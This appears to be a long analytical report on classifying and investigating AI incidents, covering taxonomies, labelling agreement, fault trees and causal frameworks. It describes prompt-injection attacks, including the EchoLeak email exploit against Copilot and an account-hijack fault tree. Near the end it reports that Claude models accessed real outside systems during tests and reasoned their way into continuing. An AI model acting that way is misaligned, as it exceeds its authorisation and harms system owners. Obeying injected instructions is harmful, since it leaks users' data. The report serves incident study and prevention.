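The objection to reporting near misses is that there could be too many of them. A public chatbot may receive attempts at manipulation every day, and if each blocked attempt counted as a near miss, the few informative cases would be hard to find among thousands of routine ones. Companies that monitor carefully would also appear to have the worst products, because they would detect more near misses. A detailed report of an attack that almost worked can also help the next attacker if the weakness hasn't been fixed.

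A narrow definition would address much of this. Like the AIID's editors, a reporting scheme could generally leave out cases where the system's own safeguard worked. Companies could report misuse of a weakness privately until it is fixed.

Making near-miss reports compulsory would be harder to justify. Most near-miss reporting systems in other industries are voluntary, and researchers broadly agree that these systems shouldn't punish people who report themselves. Article 73 excludes near misses. Under the Code of Practice, developers of general-purpose models who report a serious incident also report any pattern of near misses connected to it. That could help explain the incident, but the near misses would be reported too late to warn of it.

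### NIST's workshop on incident management

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. In May 2026 NIST held a workshop as a first step towards updating its guidance on how organisations respond to AI incidents. In the keynote, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, Thompson asked how to get beyond voluntary disclosures and media reports. In *AI Incident Database*, McGregor pointed NIST towards common data fields and standards for managing incidents.

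In NIST's opening talk, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed dividing the work into two categories: attacks on an AI system, such as prompt injection, and harm from misuse or malfunction, such as hallucination. The workstream on attacks would update existing cybersecurity guidance. The workstream on misuse and malfunction would produce new recommendations, with particular attention to national security and public safety.

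The workshop's main product so far is a report, IR 8621, which NIST announced in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says more than 400 people took part. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's recent documents use where the May material used "AI".) It lists future work that includes revising the cybersecurity guidance, helping model developers prepare for incidents, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. These are plans for guidance and don't include a reporting duty or a form.

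In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) had published more concrete advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include keeping and analysing evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and they concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Near misses count too if they carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

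A hijacked support chatbot doesn't fit that definition, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. It belongs in NIST's first workstream, with other attacks on AI. The wrong refund answer belongs in the second workstream because of its cause, but it may not be covered if NIST limits that work to national security and public safety.

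## Classifying incidents by framework categories

The most common way to link frameworks with incident databases is to label each incident with a framework's categories. A team can then start from a general risk, such as misinformation, and look up incidents with that label, or start from an incident and find the risks and guidance that share its label. The results of both searches depend on which label was chosen, and an incident can often fit several.

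### The CSET harm framework

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, developed its harm framework from real incidents. Its researchers spent a year annotating about 100 records from the AIID and refined their definitions as they went. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements before an annotator can call something an AI harm:

1. an entity, such as a person, a company or a place;
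2. a harm event or a harm issue that affected the entity;
3. a direct link between that harm and the behaviour of an AI system;
4. the AI system itself.

The third element excludes some accidents that involve AI. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff hadn't applied the brakes after a maintenance check, so that crash doesn't count. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona counts because the car's model was slow to recognise a jaywalker as a pedestrian.

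An event is harm that definitely occurred, and an issue is harm that could reasonably have occurred but didn't. Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is an event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which CSET treats as a kind of issue. If the junction is empty, it is an ordinary issue.

The framework also separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of privacy. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people might see this as only an inconvenience, while others might argue that it caused the fans or the referee emotional distress.

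Organisations can adapt CSET's framework. CSET's version for the AIID records three tangible harms (physical injury, financial loss and physical damage) and three intangible ones (detrimental content, differential treatment and violations of rights). This version doesn't separate events from issues for intangible harm, because news reports rarely give enough detail to tell them apart.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

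At CSET's original pace, people would need more than a decade to label the whole AIID. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a faster method, which became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For each incident, a program sends two requests to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models:

1. The first request includes all the raw reports. The model summarises the incident, identifies the harms, and chooses a domain, a subdomain and causal labels from the MIT taxonomies.
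2. The second request includes only the structured list of harms. The model rates the severity of each one. Mylius left out the original reports at this stage because their commentary had contributed to mistakes.

The model also writes a short justification for each label, so a user who doubts one can see the reasoning given for it.

The tracker rates the severity of ten types of harm, based on CSET's taxonomy, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius added these ratings because MIT's domains describe types of risk and have no category for death, financial loss or property damage. The tracker also assigns each incident one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels.

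The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Overview* classifies almost all the incidents as post-deployment and only 2% as pre-deployment, so filtering for post-deployment incidents would barely shorten the list. Filtering by intent is more useful because about half of the incidents are intentional.

The tracker has not yet had a full validation study. Spot-checks by Mylius suggested that for about 20% of incidents, the tracker's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* advises users to treat patterns in the tracker's 1,600 incidents as indicative.

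In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. The reviewers rated the incidents independently, then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating. Several models matched the agreed severity, domain and causal labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The update concludes that the tracker's method has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline".

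That conclusion is too generous, partly because the comparison favours the models. To take invented figures, suppose the two reviewers chose the same domain for seven out of ten incidents, then settled the other three by adopting one reviewer's answer twice and the other's once. One reviewer would match the consensus on nine incidents and the other on eight, although they matched each other on only seven. A model that matched the consensus on eight would beat the "human baseline" of seven but only equal the weaker reviewer.

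Another problem with the result for EU risk levels is that the team tested the models' instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to improve them. At first, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, particularly where they had disagreed with the consensus, and propose clearer instructions. Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline with these instructions, but this doesn't show how it would do on new incidents. MIT plans a larger study with incidents set aside for testing.

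### Air Canada's chatbot, labelled by hand

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested applying for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), airline employees later said that Air Canada didn't allow this. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the airline admitted the answer was "misleading" but argued that the same message had linked to the correct information. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that the tribunal sided with Moffatt and awarded $650.88 in damages.

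In this version of the retailer's problem, the CSET harm type is clearly financial loss, which CSET defines as the "inability to keep, have, or get something that is monetary in nature". Moffatt couldn't get the discount. The harm is tangible and it happened, so this is an event. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) also classifies the harm as financial.

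CSET's fourth element is harder to confirm. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the tribunal's decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. If the chatbot only followed a script, an annotator would have to check whether their organisation's definition of AI includes rule-based systems, because CSET leaves that choice to each organisation. The OECD's entry treats the chatbot as an AI system.

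At least three MIT subdomains fit the case, each in a different domain:

| Label | Why it fits | What the retailer's team would read next |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information (MIT) | The chatbot described a policy that didn't exist | Other false answers, such as invented court cases, and NIST's advice on confabulation |
| Lack of capability or robustness (MIT) | The chatbot failed at an ordinary customer-service task | Failures of many kinds of system, including driverless cars, and guidance on testing reliability |
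| Overreliance and unsafe use (MIT) | Moffatt relied on the answer although the message linked to the correct terms | Cases of people trusting chatbots too much, and guidance on how to present answers |
| Financial loss (CSET) | Moffatt paid more than the bereavement fare | Market crashes involving trading algorithms, deepfake scams, and the sums people lost |

The team should start with incidents in the false or misleading information category, because those are most likely to involve the same mistake. It could then turn to NIST's advice on checking the pages a chatbot cites. Following that advice would probably have caught Air Canada's error, since the airline itself said the linked page was correct.

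The capability or robustness label is accurate but too broad to help much. The financial loss label shows what a failure could cost, but it groups incidents that have little in common technically, so fixing a trading algorithm, for example, won't improve a refund chatbot.

Overreliance is the most debatable of the four labels because it places part of the problem with the customer. That was roughly the airline's defence, but the tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Still, the label would lead the retailer to ask a useful question about its own design, which is whether customers will open a link once the chatbot has given them an answer.

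Even the causal labels are open to interpretation. "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" is the obvious choice, but the tribunal's finding about reasonable care describes a human failing, so the cause could also be labeled "human" instead of "AI".

### The MIT AI Risk Navigator

In April 2026 MIT released a website that uses these categories to connect its own datasets. The site holds risks from the academic literature, AIID incidents, governance documents such as laws, and measures for reducing risk (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026, *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*). Each of the 24 subdomains has a page with a definition, a few main findings and the relevant entries from the datasets.

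Michaels and colleagues describe these pages as "co-location rather than synthesis", because readers have to draw the connections themselves. On the page for false or misleading information, the retailer's team could find descriptions of the risk, past incidents and relevant laws. The team would still have to work out which law applied to which incident, and whether anything on the page would have prevented the incident. A systematic mapping from risks to the measures that reduce them was only an idea when the site launched.

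The Navigator also gives each incident only one domain, although many incidents span several. The Air Canada chatbot case could fit under misinformation, system failures or human–computer interaction, but it can appear under only one of them. If the classifier had assigned it to misinformation, the retailer's team would miss it on the page about overreliance. The team could still find it through the site's search box, which covers every dataset at once and matches by meaning as well as by keyword.

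The limit matters more for researchers. Michaels and colleagues suggest using the site to find risks that academics discuss often but that have few recorded incidents. The labelling could cause some of those gaps. If the classifier usually files cases like Moffatt's under misinformation, overreliance will look rare however often it occurs. For future work, MIT's pilot study sensibly proposes scoring how relevant every domain is to an incident instead of choosing one.

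### Several labels per incident: RiskNet

RiskNet, the collection of incidents from English and Chinese news, already allows several domains per incident. To build it, Zhang and colleagues first used a language model to pick out articles about specific events, keeping only those that named a main actor, a type of event, an AI system and at least a time or a place. A second program then grouped articles about the same event, and a third model assigned each group MIT's domains and subdomains, causal labels and an EU risk level.

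The number of incidents counted can depend heavily on the rule for grouping articles. If article A matches B and B matches C, a simple program groups all three even when A and C describe different events. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports. They then required a new article to match every article already in the group. This stricter rule splits some incidents into several groups. It produced 476 groups from a test set of 351 real incidents, so the total of 54,386 is probably too high.

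To train and test the labelling model, experts checked and corrected labels for 2,285 incidents. On the test portion, the model's F1 score was 0.67 for the seven domains and 0.58 for subdomains. The subdomain score fell to 0.37 when every subdomain counted equally, regardless of how common it was. RiskNet is therefore likely to mislabel many incidents involving rare types of failure.

Only 54% of EU risk levels were correct here, and they were also difficult to classify in MIT's pilot. The level depends largely on what a system is for, which a news report may describe only vaguely. The retailer would do better to classify its own chatbot under the Act than to infer its risk level from similar incidents.

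### Formal ontologies: AIRO and VAIR

An ontology can record details that a label such as "misinformation" leaves out, including who deployed the system, what it was for and who suffered. It is a formal model that defines types of things and the relations between them, so that software can search for combinations. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two ontologies that work together. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides the basic structure, with 56 types of thing and 61 relations. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 sources of risk.

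AIRO describes a system by its purpose, domain, capabilities, provider, deployer and users. It then describes a risk in steps, from the source to the direct consequence and on to the impact on people. A control can apply at any of these steps. Moffatt's case might look like this:

- **Deployer:** Air Canada
- **Purpose:** answering customers' questions
- **Risk source:** unknown
- **Consequence:** the chatbot described a discount procedure that didn't exist
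- **Impact:** a passenger paid more than the bereavement fare
- **Control:** a link to the correct terms, which didn't prevent the loss

If many incidents were recorded in this form, the retailer could search for customer-service systems whose wrong answers had cost people money. The search would exclude the trading algorithms and driverless cars in the earlier table. But the risk source, which would help most with choosing a fix, is blank because the public accounts don't include it.

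Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies by hand on an invented exam-monitoring tool and two real cases from AIAAIC: Uber's facial-recognition checks on drivers, and VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. They chose real cases that had detailed documentation, so the exercise shows that the ontologies can represent a well-documented incident, but not that anyone could fill them in from a typical news report.

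Companies preparing for the EU AI Act may find the effort easier to justify, because providers of high-risk systems have to document those systems and their risks anyway. The ontologies can make the documents searchable. For a single refund chatbot, which isn't normally high-risk, a spreadsheet with the same six headings would probably be enough.

### Linking one taxonomy to another

Other tools are designed to connect existing taxonomies with a crosswalk, a table showing which entries in one scheme correspond to which entries in another. IBM's AI Risk Atlas comes with open tools for this, and Golpayegani and colleagues note that the atlas is machine-readable. It sorts risks by whether they originate in training data, at inference (when the model processes an input), in the output, in non-technical matters such as governance, or in the behaviour of AI agents.

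A crosswalk between two frameworks saves work when their categories mean nearly the same thing. For example, MIT's "false or misleading information" has a close counterpart among IBM's output risks. But MIT's "lack of capability or robustness" could correspond to problems in the training data, at inference or in the output, and a classifier would have to reread the incident reports to choose between them. Very broad categories, such as "diffusion of responsibility", may have no counterpart in a scheme made up of technical faults like "noisy training data".

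For incidents, relabeling the original reports may be better than using a crosswalk. Mylius used a language model partly because it can apply a new taxonomy to old records. Relabeling takes more computing time, but it avoids carrying over mistakes from the first set of labels.

### How often labellers agree

If two careful people give the same incident different labels, a practitioner who searches by label will miss some relevant cases. Studies of how well labelers agree mostly use either kappa or the Jaccard index. Kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected from guessing. The Jaccard index suits incidents with several labels. It divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used in total. If one person labels Air Canada's case as false information and overreliance, and another labels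 it as false information and lack of capability, they share one of three labels and the score is 0.33.

Two studies outside MIT's tracker each evaluated people and models on the same task. *Unmitigated?* (2026) applied MIT's 24 subdomains to passages from company documents, and *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested a taxonomy of AI security incidents on five cases.

| Labelling task | Between people | Between models and people |
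|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, ten incidents (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Kappa 0.31 | Several models higher, against the consensus |
| EU risk level, the same ten (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | Kappa 0.56 | Below 0 for four of eight models at first |
| MIT subdomains, company documents (*Unmitigated?*) | Jaccard 0.48–0.64 | Jaccard 0.51–0.76 |
| Security taxonomy, five incidents (*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*) | Jaccard 0.65–0.78 | Jaccard about 0.55 |

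The kappa and Jaccard figures aren't comparable, and two of the samples are tiny. Still, people disagree often enough that no model could match all of them. The subdomain result is the most relevant to MIT's categories, and it shows the model agreeing with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. But that result comes from company documents, which tend to discuss risks in general terms, whereas incident reports describe events and may leave out important facts.

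RiskNet's experts agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.74. However, both started from a language model's suggested label for each incident, which tends to make people agree even where the suggestion is wrong.

Labellers seem to agree more on what happened than on why. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, reviewers who labelled 150 of the child-related incidents reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on how the system had failed. But in the security study, the coders disagreed most about the harm fields, though two of the three had much less background in that area than the third.

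Broad categories are also easier to apply than narrow ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 300 harms from news stories into MIT's seven domains, and the model scored an F1 of 0.90 against human labels. Each item was a summary of one harm, so the model didn't have to choose the most important part of a complicated event. RiskNet's lower scores are for whole incidents, so they are probably a better guide to the performance a practitioner can expect on a database.

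Better instructions can only partly reduce disagreement between annotators. Paeth and colleagues found that extra questions about the circumstances of a harm reduced the differences between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate them, in part because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

### Whether risk categories fit real events

Some of this disagreement may come from the categories themselves. Researchers designed MIT's taxonomy to sort descriptions of possible risks, and Sidhu and colleagues list its mismatch with records of actual incidents as an open problem.

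The mismatch arises partly because the domains describe different things. "Malicious actors" refers to who caused the harm, "misinformation" to what a system produced, and "system failures" to what went wrong. A written description of a risk can focus on one of these, but a real incident usually involves several.

Real events can also fall outside a scheme. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security weakness. The models could also mark an incident "out of scope" if the harm was real but didn't come from a weakness in a language model, as with a biased hiring tool. That is reasonable for a security list, but a company that searched for incidents only by the list's categories would miss those harms. Categories based on technology also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues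 point out that a scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

A common view is that nobody has to choose a single taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's scheme for harms, MIT's for risks, and the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy for technical causes. Sidhu and colleagues argue that this variety can be useful because the schemes help answer different questions. Conflicting legal definitions are a worse problem than differing taxonomies because they determine what a company has to report.

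Air Canada's case supports the reply. "False or misleading information" and "financial loss" both apply, and together they describe the incident much better than either does alone. But using several taxonomies doesn't settle disagreements within one of them, such as whether the case belongs under misinformation or overreliance. Also, according to Sidhu and colleagues, none of the taxonomies on the AIID's site covers the whole database, so a search that requires labels from two of them leaves out any incident that either one hasn't classified.

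Labeling errors also compound when a search requires several labels. Suppose, for illustration, that three labels are each correct 80% of the time and their errors are independent. If the retailer's team searches for incidents that have all three, it will find only about half of the relevant ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If it accepts incidents with any of the three, it will find more than 99% of the relevant ones, along with many irrelevant ones. The longer list is better if the team can spend an afternoon reading it.

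## Finding the causes of an incident

Paeth and colleagues describe two crashes that involved the same self-driving vehicle and did similar harm. Unexpected braking led to one, and a misidentified stop sign led to the other. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the example to show what labels can leave out. A database could label both crashes as collisions with injuries and give both the same technical cause, "distribution shift", which means conditions unlike those in the training data. Those labels would not show that the crashes may need different fixes, because a car that notices braking sooner can still misread a sign.

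The retailer's team has the same difficulty with hijacked accounts. One chatbot might hand over an account because it followed an attacker's instructions, another because it accepted a stolen date of birth as proof of identity, and a third because faulty code attached the request to the wrong customer. All three incidents would get the same harm label, but a stricter identity check would not fix the faulty code.

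A causal factor is a condition without which an incident would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm. Most incidents have several. Reporting forms increasingly include a question about the root cause, though in 2025 Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU hadn't explained how to find one. Investigators can choose among several methods, which require quite different amounts of evidence.

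### Goals, methods and failures

The least demanding method uses only public information. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, accept that outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed, and rely on experts to infer likely causes. Their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has an annotator work through three layers:

1. **Goal:** what the system is for, such as recognising faces. Outsiders nearly always know this.
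2. **Method:** the technology behind it, such as a transformer network. Outsiders can often find this out.
3. **Failure:** the technical cause, such as distributional bias. This usually takes expert judgement.

The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential". For a hijacked support chatbot, "customer service" would be a known goal. "Language model" would be a known method if the company had named its supplier. "Prompt injection" and "weak identity check" might be marked as potential failures, and the retailer's team could test its own chatbot for each.

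The best part of the scheme is that it marks which labels are findings and which are experts' guesses, but this distinction is easy to lose. Anyone who counts failures without separating the two will report guesses as findings. Even a correct label can be too coarse, as with "distributional bias" for the chatbot that insulted minority groups. With the developer's records, an investigator could ask a more useful question, such as whether the instructions to the people rating the chatbot's answers had biased its training.

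### Fault trees

Fault-tree analysis, a long-established method in engineering, starts from the harmful event and works backwards. At each step the analyst asks what would have been enough to produce the event above, and whether the conditions had to occur together ("and") or whether any one of them would do ("or"). A small tree for the retailer could look like this:

**An attacker takes over a customer's account.** This requires A *and* B *and* C.

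- **A.** The chatbot has permission to change account details.
- **B.** The chatbot starts a change for the attacker, because
  - **B1.** the attacker's text overrides its instructions, *or*
  - **B2.** the attacker successfully poses as the customer.
- **C.** Nothing outside the chatbot stops the change, because
  - **C1.** no separate identity check exists, *or*
  - **C2.** the check accepts details that the attacker has.

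The analyst then lists what engineers call minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event. The four here are A with B1 and C1, A with B1 and C2, A with B2 and C1, and A with B2 and C2. A filter that catches every injected instruction would remove only the two sets that contain B1. Taking away the chatbot's permission would remove all four, and so would adding a separate check that no attacker could pass.

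With good data, a tree can also give a probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of attempts get the chatbot to start a change and that the identity check lets through 5% of impostors. If the two failures are independent, multiplying these rates gives 0.5%, or one attempt in 200. But an attacker with stolen personal details may both convince the chatbot and pass the check, and for that attacker the real figure could be 10% or more.

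To use the tree on a past incident, an investigator needs records of the chatbot's permissions, the conversation and the identity check. A news story that a chatbot gave away an account establishes A, because the chatbot must have had the permission. It also shows that B and C happened, but not through which branches, and the right fix depends on the branch.

Language models can quickly propose branches for a fault tree. Sidhu and colleagues report that in 2024 Mylius, who later developed the method behind the MIT AI Incident Tracker, demonstrated fault-tree analysis in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports. This could save an analyst time and might reveal a branch nobody had considered, but someone still has to check which candidates were actual causes.

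### Accidents as failures of control

Fault trees work well when something broke, but they are less suited to accidents in which every part worked as intended. Suppose the retailer shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30. The web team updates the policy page on time, but the chatbot reads from a copy that refreshes once a month, so it quotes the old terms for three weeks. Customers complain to shop staff, who refund them but take no further action, so the team behind the chatbot never hears of the problem.

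Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a theory of accidents called the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). As *When AI Fails, What's Next?* explains, STAMP treats safety as a matter of control. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain operations, and operators constrain the technical process. Each level sends instructions down and needs feedback from below. Accidents happen when a safety constraint is missing or unenforced, or when feedback is missing, wrong or late.

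In the refund example, nobody was responsible for updating the copy of the policy when the policy changed, so a constraint was missing. Complaints made at the shop counter also didn't reach the chatbot team. A fault tree would probably have led the team to the outdated copy. Passing complaints on to the team would also help with the next wrong answer, whatever its cause.

Leveson's method for applying STAMP to an accident that has already happened is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The investigator:

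1. defines the system, the hazard and the safety constraint that failed, and sets out the events without assigning blame;
2. draws the control structure as it stood at the time;
3. works out, for each person or component in it, why their actions made sense given what they knew;
4. looks for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or slow drift in how people work;
5. recommends changes and arranges for somebody to check that they worked.

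Most of this depends on interviews and internal documents, and hardly any of it can come from newspapers. The method is also slow and has no obvious stopping point, since almost any failure leads back to a management decision if one keeps asking. It would be excessive for a single wrong refund, but it seems more worthwhile for a serious incident or a mistake that recurs after the team thought it had fixed it.

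*When AI Fails, What's Next?* applies the same theory to what companies do after an incident. It argues that when a company denies an incident, it blocks or delays the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, which can prolong the harm.

### A framework for AI agents

STAMP applies to any kind of system, while Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents, which act through tools such as browsers, databases and payment systems. Their framework sorts causes into three groups and links each to the evidence that would confirm it. The retailer examples here are invented.

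| Group | What it covers | Possible finding at the retailer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools) | The scaffolding doesn't screen messages for injected instructions | System prompt, change logs, logs from each component |
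| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available | The chatbot has wider access to accounts than refunds require | Users' messages, retrieved pages, tool permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The chatbot treats a claimed identity as a confirmed one | The model's written reasoning, answers and actions |

System and contextual factors give rise to the cognitive errors, which come immediately before the harm. "Cognitive" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of error with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to see that subscriptions need recurring bills (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision), or leave out the error handling (action).

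The grouping helps most when the visible mistake is far from its cause. In another example, a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice, but sometimes a limit on requests blocks the lookup and the agent gives generic advice. To the customer this looks like a poor model, and the company might pay for a better one, which wouldn't fix the blocked lookup.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information showed that an attacker could get malicious text into the inbox and that the scaffolding hadn't filtered it out. It didn't show whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request, or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.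 To find out, an investigator would need the logs, the model's reasoning, and documents on Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. Separating emails from instructions more clearly might fix the first problem, but it would help much less with the second.

Such evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved business customers had agreements that developers would store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer where an agent handles money or accounts. The retailer therefore has to decide before anything goes wrong which records to keep, including the exact model version and the chatbot's permissions on each date.

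Full access doesn't guarantee an answer either. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had all the records but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause it. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what produced its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues offer the framework as a source of hypotheses and haven't tested whether two investigators using it would reach the same conclusion.

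### What records show about responsibility

The AIID's editors have tried to obtain technical detail by inviting the companies involved to respond publicly. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the results in *From Incidents to Insights*. In March 2025 they downloaded 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, and sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports on the 48 incidents where editors had tagged at least one report as a response.

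Of 163 tagged reports, only five were official, voluntary responses from a developer or deployer. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 matches the paper's figure of 97% for reports that didn't qualify.) These five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, and a security company's report on a robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from the incidents, but none explained what it had learned or would change.

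Richards and colleagues conclude that the database is poorly suited to technical learning. They propose using it to study how people respond when AI does harm, for which news coverage is a good source. Their main finding is that having an identifiable company to blame doesn't make a response more likely:

| Who was responsible | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
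|---|---|---|
| One known organisation both built and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Developer and deployer both unknown | 9.4% | 29% |

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 48 incidents, 33% is about 16 cases and 45% would be about 22, a gap that chance could produce. The gap for unknown parties is too large for chance to explain, but it exists because editors had begun to tag reactions from anyone. Anonymous deepfake makers don't issue statements, so the tagged responses were other people's angry reactions. For example, the record of fake nude images of students circulating at a New Jersey high school has 21 "responses", which trace the reactions of parents, the school, the police and eventually members of Congress who reintroduced a bill.

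So the figures provide little evidence about whether companies answer for their failures, but better evidence that people organise and demand new laws when nobody else can be held to account. This is useful to legislators, and companies can learn something from it about which failures will cause an outcry.

Richards and colleagues found no responses where another business had deployed a large technology company's language model. The retailer therefore shouldn't count on its supplier to explain a chatbot failure publicly.

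### An investigation by the developer

Anthropic has published a much fuller account of one set of failures. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find secret information on a practice target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known about it.

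Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised the diagnosis. It attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on.

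The evidence for bias in the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, comes from a comparison with fresh copies of the model. Researchers showed the copies each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so after only 1% of its actions.

Researchers also replayed three of the incidents from chosen points, changed what the model saw, and counted how often it went ahead. This comes close to directly testing a causal factor, since it shows what happens when one condition changes.

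| Model | What made little difference | What stopped or reduced the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems were real | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet ended the original plan, though in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a long-established business (action rate 69% before, 67% after) | A notice refusing access (23%); a direct prohibition from the operator (0%) |
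| An internal research model | Recognising a real company's name (it backed off in 5.5% of replays) | Permission to give up, after which it always abandoned the task within four turns of its target going offline |

All three incidents would have the same harm label, unauthorised access to outside systems. But the replays suggest that clear limits on authorisation would have helped most with Opus 4.7, and a way to quit with the research model. Mythos 5 is harder to fix by wording, because a reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The open connection was a causal factor in every case, so closing it would have prevented all three incidents, though it would not have changed the models' behaviour.

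Outsiders could not have found some of these causes. Only Anthropic could study the unreleased research model or compare the models' internal activity during the incidents with what they wrote, and only Anthropic knew how it had trained them. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic still found no single root cause.

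Anthropic has an interest in how this account makes it look. Several conclusions favour the company, including that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, that it isn't a new kind of misalignment, and that newer models do better. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two later models. Other conclusions are embarrassing, such as those about the training decision and the pre-release testing that gave no warning, and these make the account more believable. But Anthropic chose the experiments, and language models did most of the grading.

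Outsiders can check part of it because Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR gets wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This access is far greater than the AIID's editors ever get, but it still depends on the developer's consent.

### Guessing causes from news stories

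Anthropic's July diagnosis relied too heavily on the models' own explanations, even though its investigators had complete transcripts. Someone working from press coverage has much less evidence, and the articles may give different causes. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the incidents "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures". eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quoted an August statement in which Anthropic blamed both operational security and the models' behaviour. A database editor who read only the first article could reasonably label the cause "misconfiguration", and a company searching for lessons about its own agents would then probably miss the case.

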